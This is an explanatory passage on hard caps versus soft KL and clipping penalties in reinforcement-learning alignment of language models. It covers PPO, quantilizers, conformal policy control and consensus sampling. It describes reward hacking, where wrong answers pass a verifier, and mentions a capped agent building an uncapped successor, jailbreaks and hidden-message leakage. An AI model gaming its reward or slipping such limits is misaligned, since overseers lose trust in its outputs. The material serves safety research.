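# Hard caps on update size as a safeguard in AI alignment

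## What caps, clips and penalties limit

A hard cap on update size is a set limit on some measure of how much an AI system changes during training. It applies however much reward a larger change would earn. Developers of language models use hard caps, along with similar but looser methods, in alignment training, where they adjust an already capable model to behave as they intend. The scores used in this training are imperfect, so optimizing hard for them can produce a model that scores well but behaves badly. Limiting how much the model can change is one way to reduce the damage.

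Most of these devices are used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, a scoring system rates them, and training changes the model's parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely. Researchers call this model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point in a text its policy gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

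### One training step

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a typical training step. The model writes a group of answers to one question, such as a mathematics problem, and a checking program or a second model scores each answer. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each.

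Next comes the gradient, the direction in which to nudge the parameters. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give, it is the average over sampled tokens of

$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, $a_t$ the token and $s_t$ the text before it. A step along this direction makes tokens from good answers likelier and tokens from bad answers less likely.

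Generating answers is slow, so developers usually take several gradient steps on one batch before sampling another. After the first step, the model has changed, so the remaining answers in the batch come from an outdated policy. To correct for this, the program weights each token by its probability ratio, which is the new policy's probability of the token divided by the old policy's. The correction works only while the two policies stay close. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one that the old data can predict their performance. Training quickly goes wrong outside this region. On seven simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues found that training with neither a clip nor a penalty averaged −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average is negative because training on one robot ended far below random.

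A developer can put a limit at several points in this step, and the earliest is the score. Training uses a proxy reward, which approximates what the designers want. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study proxies that simply pass or fail an answer. A program can pass every available test but fail on inputs that the tests omit, and it still receives the same reward as a correct program. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct and another 10% are wrong but pass. If training shifts those figures to 45% and 25%, the proxy reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while correctness falls, which is reward hacking. A cap on reward limits how much any one output can receive, but the hacking in this example occurs even though the reward is already capped at 1.

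Developers can shrink the gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. They can also restrain the probability ratio. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm by Schulman and colleagues on which DeepSeek's method builds, does this by removing the incentive to push the ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Developers can also restrain the model's total drift from a reference model, a fixed or slowly changing copy that they treat as trusted.

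If the model is an agent that acts in an environment, designers can also limit how much its actions affect its surroundings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which compares each action with a baseline action and penalizes the agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. This limits the agent's effects rather than its updates, so its parameters may change enormously in training as long as the actions it chooses have little effect. The method is still relevant to update caps because the designer faces the same problem in both cases. The designer does not fully trust the reward and cannot measure harm directly, so they limit something measurable in the hope that this will also limit harm.

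### How far a policy has moved

Take a model whose whole vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe", and suppose that a few gradient steps change its next-word probabilities as follows.

| Word | Old policy | New policy | Probability ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| no | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.67 | +0.06 |
| maybe | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | +0.04 |

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is half the sum of the absolute changes, here ½(0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.10, and it lies between 0 and 1.

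KL divergence is the average log probability ratio between two policies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is 0.063 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) with the new policy as $P$ and the old one as $Q$. Swapping them gives 0.044, because the average is then weighted by the old policy's probabilities. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that penalties on drift from a reference model usually put the new policy first, and that this direction heavily penalizes probability placed where the reference model put little. Of the three words, "maybe" changed least in probability, yet it adds more to the 0.063 than "no" does. The divergences at each token add up over a whole answer, so totals of several nats are ordinary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues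 (2019) aimed for 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations.

Pinsker's inequality states that the square of total variation is at most half the KL divergence, so a genuine cap on KL also caps total variation. The link between total variation and the ratio is looser. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that total variation equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1 over the old policy's samples, so a training program that uses one sampled token has only a one-sample estimate of that average. In the table, the true total variation is 0.10, but a sampled "yes" would give an estimate of 0.06 and a sampled "maybe" would give 2, which is impossible because total variation cannot exceed 1. A band of 0.8 to 1.2 would not clip "yes", although its probability changed by the largest amount.

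### Five devices

Papers use "constraint", "clip" and "regularization" rather freely, and the formulas are a better guide than the names.

| Device | Formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | $\arg\min_{\hat\pi} \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \Vert \tilde\pi)$ subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{old}}) \le \epsilon$ | The nearest permitted policy replaces the proposed policy $\tilde\pi$ |
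| Clipping a value | $\min(\max(x, a), b)$ | The threshold replaces any value beyond it |
| Masking a gradient | $M_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, with $M_t$ equal to 0 or 1 | Some samples contribute nothing to the step |
| Fixed penalty | $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Drift costs reward at a constant price $\beta$ |
| Adaptive penalty | The same, raising $\beta$ when drift exceeds a target and lowering it when drift falls short | The price moves until drift settles near the target |

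Projection comes closest to a hard cap on the policy. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted blend of the old and proposed policies' log probabilities, with just enough weight on the old policy to meet the limit. If the limit in the three-word example were 0.02 nats, the proposed probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would become roughly 0.844, 0.127 and 0.029. The training program computes its objective from the projected policy, but the network's own output can still lie outside the limit, and people later use the network without the projection. *TROLL* adds a further term that pulls the network's output towards its projection.

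The effect of clipping depends on which value the program clips. Clipping a reward caps it, so no output can earn more than the threshold. Clipping a probability ratio changes a number in the training objective but does not change the model's probabilities. Suppose the token "maybe" earned a positive advantage and its ratio has reached 5. PPO replaces the ratio with the constant 1.2, which has no gradient, so the token contributes nothing to the step. The method that the developer MiniMax used in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and kept in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) clips the ratio only as a weight on the token's gradient. With the same ceiling, "maybe" would still push the policy in the same direction, but with a weight of 1.2 instead of 5. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), which compares both kinds of clipping, notes the same contrast.

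Masking explicitly excludes samples from an update, which PPO's clip does implicitly. DeepSeek's rule drops a whole answer from the step if its advantage is negative and its average log ratio between the old and current policies exceeds a threshold. DeepSeek reports that this stabilized some otherwise unstable training runs. But it does not narrow the gap between the two policies. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that zeroing the gradients of single tokens changes the direction of the next step but does not narrow the existing gap, so it does not restore the theoretical guarantee of improvement.

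A fixed penalty has no threshold. Lambert derives the policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times KL. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one output's reward is one unit higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Larger reward differences lead to more drift, and the penalty sets no maximum. Ziegler and colleagues call their penalty a "KL constraint", but they report that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

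That inconsistency led them to the adaptive version. After each update, their controller computes the relative error between the measured KL and the target, clips it to 20% in either direction, and changes $\beta$ by a tenth of the result. If KL is 12 nats and the target is 8, the 50% error is clipped to 20% and $\beta$ rises by 2%. Schulman and colleagues used a coarser rule that doubles $\beta$ when the divergence exceeds one and a half times its target and halves it when the divergence falls below two thirds of the target. In both cases the developer sets a level, as with a hard cap, but the policy can overshoot it while $\beta$ adjusts. Schulman and colleagues reported that such overshoots occurred but were rare.

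The devices are less distinct than the table suggests. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces the gradient of PPO's clip exactly. The coefficient is zero except where the clip would remove a sample's gradient, where it is just large enough to cancel the advantage.

### Limits per update and limits on the total

DeepSeek's training formula makes two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The probability ratio compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest batch, so its baseline changes with every batch. The KL penalty compares the current policy with the reference model, so only the penalty measures how far the policy has moved since training began.

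Small changes can add up to a large one when a limit applies only to each update. If each update may move the policy by 0.01 in total variation, a hundred updates in the same direction can move all the probability. The projection in *TROLL* is a per-update limit of this kind, measured from the previous policy. A limit on the total change still allows one update to make all of that change at once.

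The two limits also guard against different failures. A per-update limit keeps the batch informative about the policy being trained on it. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a limit on total change partly because their reward model (a network trained to predict human judgments) was reliable only on text like its training data, and a policy that drifts far enough produces text unlike that data.

A per-update limit can stop having any effect without a change to the code. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game with a single update per batch. The current policy was identical to the policy that generated the batch, so the ratio stayed at exactly 1 and the clip never acted. The model improved for a while, but it drifted far from the reference model and collapsed. Their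 main runs had no penalty on total drift because, they argued, learning to reason often requires moving far from the starting point. DeepSeek similarly found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Total drift therefore often has no limit in training where automated checkers supply the reward.

### Three views

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, want hard caps for non-negotiable requirements but accept penalties for mere preferences. A penalty coefficient sets how heavily a violation counts against other goals, they argue, but not how much violation is allowed, so a developer can relax the requirement in what looks like routine tuning. Their argument concerns deep learning in general. Other researchers prefer soft penalties to clips. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces PPO's clip with a quadratic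 penalty, which still provides a gradient where the clip would provide none. A third view is that limiting update size, whether by cap or penalty, is the wrong safeguard to rely on. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers, because the checker gives both the same verdict. They count limits on policy updates among such corrections, and turn instead to audits that reveal which accepted answers are correct.

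The dispute is over whether a cap limits the quantity it names, and whether that quantity tracks harm. Clipping a reward does limit the reward, but the formula for clipping a probability ratio does not by itself guarantee that the ratio stays within the limit. In the three-word example, the update had a total variation of 0.10. It made a harmful answer five times as likely if the harmful answer is "maybe", but less likely if it is "yes".

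## The case for hard caps

Ramirez and colleagues argue for hard caps using the example of a company that requires its language model to produce no unsafe responses. If an engineer builds this requirement into training as a penalty with a fixed weight, the trained model might produce a few unsafe responses in return for being slightly more helpful, although nobody decided that this was acceptable. A stated limit is a claim about the model that is true or false, so others can check it and object to it, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number rather than a tuning weight. With a penalty, auditors can still measure how many unsafe responses the model produces, but they have no agreed level to compare the result with.

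### A problem that no fixed penalty solves

Some problems also have an answer that no fixed penalty weight can find. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. Over this range the cosine falls from 1 to 0 and the sine rises from 0 to 1, so the best choice is the largest $x$ the limit permits, $x^* = \arcsin \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, $x^*$ is $\pi/6$ (about 0.524) and the cosine there is 0.866.

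Now replace the limit with a penalty of weight $c$, and minimize

$$P_c(x) = \cos x + c \sin x.$$

The second derivative, $-\cos x - c \sin x$, is negative between the endpoints, so the curve bulges upwards and its lowest point must be at one end. At the ends, $P_c(0) = 1$ and $P_c(\pi/2) = c$. Any weight below 1 therefore leads to $x = \pi/2$, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 leads to $x = 0$, where the sine is 0, well within the limit, but the cosine is at its worst value. At exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives $\pi/6$.

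The Lagrange multiplier, here $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, or 0.577, does not work as the weight. It makes the slope of $P_c$ zero at the constrained answer, $\pi/6$, but because the curve bulges upwards, this is its highest point. The penalized objective is 1.155 there, compared with 1 at the left end and 0.577 at the right.

In convex problems, the right fixed weight recovers the constrained answer, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem. Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that target the limit directly, and illustrate them with an adaptive penalty much like the one Ziegler and colleagues used for KL. On the cosine problem, the simplest version oscillates or gets stuck at an endpoint. With damping, it found the constrained answer at all the limits they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. Like other adaptive penalties, it can still overshoot the limit along the way.

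### How much tuning a penalty needs

To measure how many training runs it takes to choose a weight by trial and error, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small image classifier that had to keep at most 50% of its connections active. They started with weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active. Each new weight was between the two that had come closest to the target from above and below. Five more runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which they accepted because it was within one percentage point of the target. Earlier work had solved the same kind of problem in one run with a constrained method.

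This evidence is weaker than "seven runs against one" suggests. The run with 25.3% of connections active already met the requirement, and its accuracy on the training data was 99.97%, against 99.99% for the accepted network. The accepted network was also slightly over the limit. So the search measures the effort of landing close to a limit, which in this case gained almost nothing.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half from each class, and required its average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. Meeting this requirement lowers accuracy, and overshooting it lowers accuracy further. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights between 0 and 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%. The next, 2.15, raised it to 75% and reduced accuracy to 74%, and the five largest raised it to 89% or more, with accuracy around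 50%. They then used the same 20 numbers to set how quickly an adjustable weight responds to violations. Fifteen of them brought the average to 70%, with 84% accuracy. A finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a fixed weight that works, as they acknowledge, but a developer would have to know to look there. The adjustable weight added about 5% to the running time.

They concede several other points. Fixed penalties are simple to program and often work well enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, partly because the program has to estimate violations from small batches of data. A model that satisfies a limit during training can also break it on new data, although penalties have the same weakness. They also accept penalties for proxies that have no clear threshold.

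The concession about proxies matters most for update size, because people object to what a model does, and its distance from the reference model is only a proxy for that. A developer could announce a cap of 8 nats, and auditors could confirm that the model stays within it, without anyone knowing whether 8 nats is safe. The accountability argument supports a cap on update size only if someone can derive the level from a tolerance for harm, which is possible for one kind of cap.

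### A cap on the ratio is a cap on harm

Suppose that no output's probability may exceed $1/q$ times its probability under the reference model, for some $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $h(y)$ be the harm that output $y$ causes, which is zero or more. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,h(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h].$$

The proof just replaces each output's probability with the most the cap allows. With $q = 0.1$, expected harm is at most ten times the reference model's. The developer does not need to know which outputs are harmful, and the bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. It also holds no matter how wrong the proxy reward is, even if its errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are fairly common).

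Jessica Taylor based an agent design on this bound in *Quantilizers*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized it in a 2015 announcement, *New paper*. A quantilizer ranks actions from a reference distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by the reference probabilities. Suppose the reference is a human trader who is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the most profitable plan would crash the market. A profit-maximizing agent would always choose that plan. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the 100 most profitable plans, so it chooses the crash with a probability of 1%, ten times the human's 0.1%.

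Quantilizers are also the best possible design in a worst-case sense, a result restated in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). Suppose the designer knows only that the reference causes at most $k$ units of unmeasured harm on average. In the worst case, all of this harm comes from the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is $1/q$, the agent can guarantee only its expected utility minus $k/q$. Because only the largest factor affects the worst-case harm, the agent does best to raise its best actions by the full factor and drop the rest, as a quantilizer does. *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem is the important part of the work, since staying close to a trusted policy is already common practice. It also suggests that drawing $N$ samples and keeping the best is simpler and almost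 as good. This method also obeys a ratio cap, because an output's chance of appearing somewhere in $N$ draws is at most $N$ times its chance in one.

The quantilizer's guarantee requires that harm be zero or more, because large unmeasured benefits from some actions can hide large harms from others in the reference's average. A quantilizer might then select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. Carey proves that if unmeasured value has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the reference has any guarantee. If unmeasured harm has a known maximum and unmeasured benefit has none, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

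Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the proxy reward differed from the real goal. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to fall over. Quantilizers achieved the real goal better than ordinary agents on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q$ at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theorem's conditions held only for a pinball game, one of the two tasks where imitation did better. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring human demonstrations, and nothing forced their probabilities to obey the cap. The results are therefore mild evidence for filtering demonstrations by score, but they do little to test the guarantee.

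### Where the trusted reference comes from

The bound is a multiple of the reference model's own rate of harm, so it is only useful if that rate is low. With a ratio cap of 148, if the reference does something harmful once in a million outputs, the capped model does it at most 0.015% of the time. If the reference does it once in a thousand outputs, the limit is about 15%, and if the reference's rate is above 0.7%, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. Confirming with 95% confidence that the reference's rate is below one in a million requires about three million samples without a single harmful output, and someone who can recognize such an output.

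*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where trusted distributions would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It describes $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. This partly undercuts the accountability argument, since an engineer under pressure can turn that knob as easily as a penalty weight. Unlike a change in a penalty weight, however, a change in the cap from 10 to 100 has a stated meaning, which is that the worst-case harm is now ten times as high.

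*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to set the cap's level from data. The user states a tolerated rate of violations and supplies a safe policy that already meets it. The program records the safe policy's outputs and which of them broke the rule. It then tries ratio limits in order, starting with the strictest. For each limit, it reweights the recorded outputs to estimate how often the new policy would break the rule, and adds an allowance for the next, unseen case. It chooses the last limit before the estimate first exceeds the tolerance. When the system is in use, rejection sampling (drawing outputs and discarding some of them at random) enforces that limit on its outputs without retraining.

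They calibrate $\beta$, but the largest ratio can be slightly higher. Their method cuts each probability to at most $\beta$ times the safe policy's and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which can push some ratios back above $\beta$. In the three-word example, a $\beta$ of 1.5 gives a largest ratio of 1.58. This does not affect the calibration, because the risk estimate uses the rescaled policy, but an auditor who read $\beta$ as the cap could slightly underestimate the largest ratio.

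In one test, Prinster and colleagues trained a small language model to design sequences in a synthetic version of a protein-design problem. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the problem. The cap controlled this rate, and tolerating a failure rate somewhat above 60% even led to slightly better designs, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a 60% failure rate is too high for safety-critical use. The guarantee also holds only on average, over situations like those in the calibration data. It includes a small extra term for how much the chosen limit depends on any single observation, and the program can only approximate the exact weights. Users who deliberately search for harmful prompts would change those situations, which could void the guarantee.

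If a developer can't trust any single model, they can build a reference from several. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm for combining $k$ models. It assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, but the developer doesn't need to know which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model assigns to it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. If it accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it gives no answer.

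Suppose two of three models are safe and give a dangerous output a probability of 0.001, while a malicious third model gives it 0.5. The algorithm draws this output 16.7% of the time but accepts it only 0.6% of the time, so any one round returns it with a probability of 0.001, the same as under the safe models. Over $R$ rounds, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The algorithm returns no output when the safe models disagree, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in their outputs. The method also gives less protection against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), because the same prompt often works on many models.

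A capped agent might also build another agent that has no cap. MIRI answers that if the reference almost never hands its decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds successors. Both points seem right. The cap helps if the reference rarely builds agents, but much less if the reference is a model that writes such software every day.

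### Many choices in a row

A ratio cap on single choices can fail badly over a sequence. Suppose a trader sells a certain stock on a random 10% of days, and harm results only from selling on ten days in a row. Over ten days, the trader has a one in ten billion chance of causing the harm. If selling scores highest every day, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day will always sell, so it is certain to cause the harm. Each choice stays within a ratio cap of 10, but over ten days the ratio is $10^{10}$. MIRI's summary lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the design's known weaknesses.

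If each day's harm depended only on that day's choice, total harm would still be at most ten times the trader's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an independence assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to decisions over many steps. Many serious harms violate this assumption because they require a series of actions that are each ordinary on their own.

The alternative is to cap the ratio for the whole sequence, which leaves very little room for change at each token. A cap of 148 on a 1,000-token answer allows an average factor of 1.005 per token. A model that made just 53 of the tokens 10% more likely, perhaps through a harmless change of style, would exceed it. By comparison, PPO's usual per-token ceiling of 1.2 would allow the whole answer a ratio of about $e^{182}$, even if every token stayed within it. A strict cap on whole answers still allows large improvements. Keeping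 the best of 148 samples satisfies the cap, and with a perfect scorer that would raise the share of correct answers from 1% to 77%.

The same accumulation happens across separate conversations. Kalai and colleagues prove that one response from their algorithm can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a hidden message. If $R$ is 15, the limit is 4 bits per response, so the bound would allow 14 responses to reveal a 16-digit card number. Copyright researchers have also found limits to ratio caps. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proposes that, on each prompt, a model should stay close to one trained without the protected work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this condition, with a cap on the largest ratio, and still enable users to copy a work verbatim.

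### A KL cap and a ratio cap compared

The copyright proposal allows either the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, or the logarithm of the largest ratio. These two measures give very different protection against rare events.

Let an event have a probability of $p$ under the reference model and $p'$ under the new one. The way to raise the event's probability at the lowest cost in KL is to multiply every output in the event by one factor and every other output by another. The divergence is then

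$$p' \log\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

If an event has a reference probability of one in a million and a probability of $p' = 0.41$ after the update, the KL divergence is about $0.41 \times \log 410{,}000 + 0.59 \times \log 0.59 = 5.30 - 0.31 = 4.99$ nats. A hard cap of 5 nats therefore permits the event to happen about 41% of the time.

The matching ratio cap is $e^5$, or about 148. The comparison is fair because an average log ratio can't exceed the largest one, so any policy that satisfies this cap also stays within 5 nats. The ratio cap limits the event's probability to at most 148 in a million, or 0.015%, while the KL cap allows about 2,800 times as much.

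| KL cap (nats) | Matching ratio cap | Event's highest probability under the KL cap | Under the ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 148 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 76% | 2.2% |

Even the strictest KL cap in the table lets a one-in-a-million event become a one-in-a-hundred event. A total variation cap of 0.01 allows about the same increase, since the policy can move 1% of its probability anywhere. Swapping the two policies in the KL formula weakens the protection, because a cap of 5 nats would then let the event's probability rise to 99.3%.

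These are worst cases, since a model reaches 41% only if training rewards the event so strongly that the model uses the whole allowance on it. But developers want a safeguard for just this situation, in which the reward strongly favours some rare, harmful output, and there the choice of what to cap can matter more than whether the cap is hard. A soft penalty can even do better than a hard cap on the wrong quantity. The best policy for a fixed KL penalty scales reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 148 when $\beta$ is 0.2. That policy would keep the one-in-a-million event below 0.015% without a hard cap, provided that training finds the policy and the rewards stay within their range.

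## The case for soft penalties

The bound of $e^{1/\beta}$ and the argument for soft penalties both come from the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts, so the model changes a lot where the reward for changing is large and hardly at all where it is small. A hard cap allows the same maximum change in both cases.

### The policy a KL penalty favours

With a fixed KL penalty, training tries to maximize

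$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Lambert's formula for the best policy, with $Z$ as the rescaling factor, is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective leaves

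$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is positive unless the two policies are identical, in which case it is zero. So only $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Yifan Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, rearranges this result into one equation per output:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - c, \qquad c = \beta \log Z.$$

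An output becomes more likely if its reward exceeds $c$ and less likely if its reward is below $c$, and the log ratio is proportional to the gap. In the three-word example, if the old policy is the reference, "maybe" starts at 1%. With $\beta$ set to 0.2, if "maybe" earns a reward of 1 and the other words earn nothing, the best policy produces "maybe" 60% of the time. If "maybe" earns only 0.2, the best policy produces it 2.7% of the time. PPO's band would remove the incentive to go beyond 1.2% on one batch, however large the reward.

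The equation also implies that, under the best policy, every output earns the same reward, $c$, after the penalty. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that the penalized objective equals the reward a policy would still earn if an adversary could alter the rewards within a limit that depends on $\beta$. The adversary does the most damage by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each output's reward, which takes the most from outputs whose probability training has raised by the largest factor. A KL penalty therefore gives some protection against a faulty proxy reward, but only against errors within that limit. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the adversary can lower the reward of an output that the reference produces 1% of the time by at most 0.92, and that of a one-in-a-million output by at most 2.8, far less than the error of a proxy that overrates a dangerous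 output by 10.

### The penalty as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. For example, if $r(y)$ is the log probability that a sentence $y$ is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, then $\exp(r)$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution conditional on the sentence being inoffensive. If two sentences are equally likely under the reference model, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3, $\pi^*$ produces them in the ratio 3 to 1.

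Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring sequence. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They argue that the penalty should be part of the goal itself, because developers want a model that still writes varied and fluent text.

An absolute rule can also fit into this framework. If a chatbot must never swear, the target policy gives every output with a curse word a probability of zero and leaves the others in their original proportions. If 5% of the reference's outputs contain a curse word, removing them all produces a KL divergence from the reference of only $-\log 0.95$, or 0.05 nats. A supporter of penalties can therefore accept hard limits on what the model produces while still objecting to a hard cap on how far it moves from the reference.

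The Bayesian reading is less helpful for choosing the size of $\beta$, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on such settings. At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1 in favor of a response, and few reward models are reliable enough to justify that.

### Past the boundary

Critics of hard boundaries also make the more practical complaint that once PPO's clip removes a token's gradient, the model learns nothing more from that token in that step, although the developer has paid to generate it. Nothing pulls the token's ratio back either, and the ratio may keep moving because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

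Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, reply that the zero-gradient region is an intentional feature of PPO, since a token that has already moved as far as the designer wanted should stop contributing to the gradient. That seems a fair answer for tokens just past the edge, but weaker for tokens well beyond it.

The proposed replacements differ in how much of the ordinary gradient they keep. That gradient is $r_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, where $r_t$ is the probability ratio. The table applies the replacements to the three-word example, assuming that "yes" earned a negative advantage and the other two words positive ones, so all three have moved in the favoured direction. A negative weight pushes the token back towards its old probability.

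| Word | Old and new probability | PPO's clip, 0.8 to 1.2 | Penalty on the ratio, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Probability smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Penalty on the probability change, $\delta = 0.15$ | The same, $\delta = 12.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.90, 0.80 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
| no | 0.09, 0.15 | 0 | −2.33 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| maybe | 0.01, 0.05 | 0 | −19 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.997 |

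### A quadratic penalty on the ratio

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* replaces the clipped objective with

$$r_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(r_t - 1)^2.$$

The penalized objective is highest at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and $1-\epsilon$ for a negative one, which are the edges of PPO's clipping range. The gradient shrinks steadily as the ratio approaches the edge and reverses beyond it.

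The first experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, with no penalty on total drift. The main variable was the number of passes over each batch, since more passes take the policy further from the one that generated the data. With four passes, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.4% on the MATH500 benchmark with clipping and 77.2% with the penalty. With 16 passes, it scored 8.0% with clipping and 75.8% with the penalty. The model had scored 75.6% before training, so the penalty prevented a collapse, but training for 16 passes brought essentially no gain on this test.

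The results were worse on models without instruction tuning. At 16 passes, the penalized runs also broke down at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 20.6% on MATH500. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the best penalized 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 57.0%, compared with 72.9% for the best clipped one. The paper attributes the gap to weaker instruction-following, since the penalized models more often left answers unfinished or switched language.

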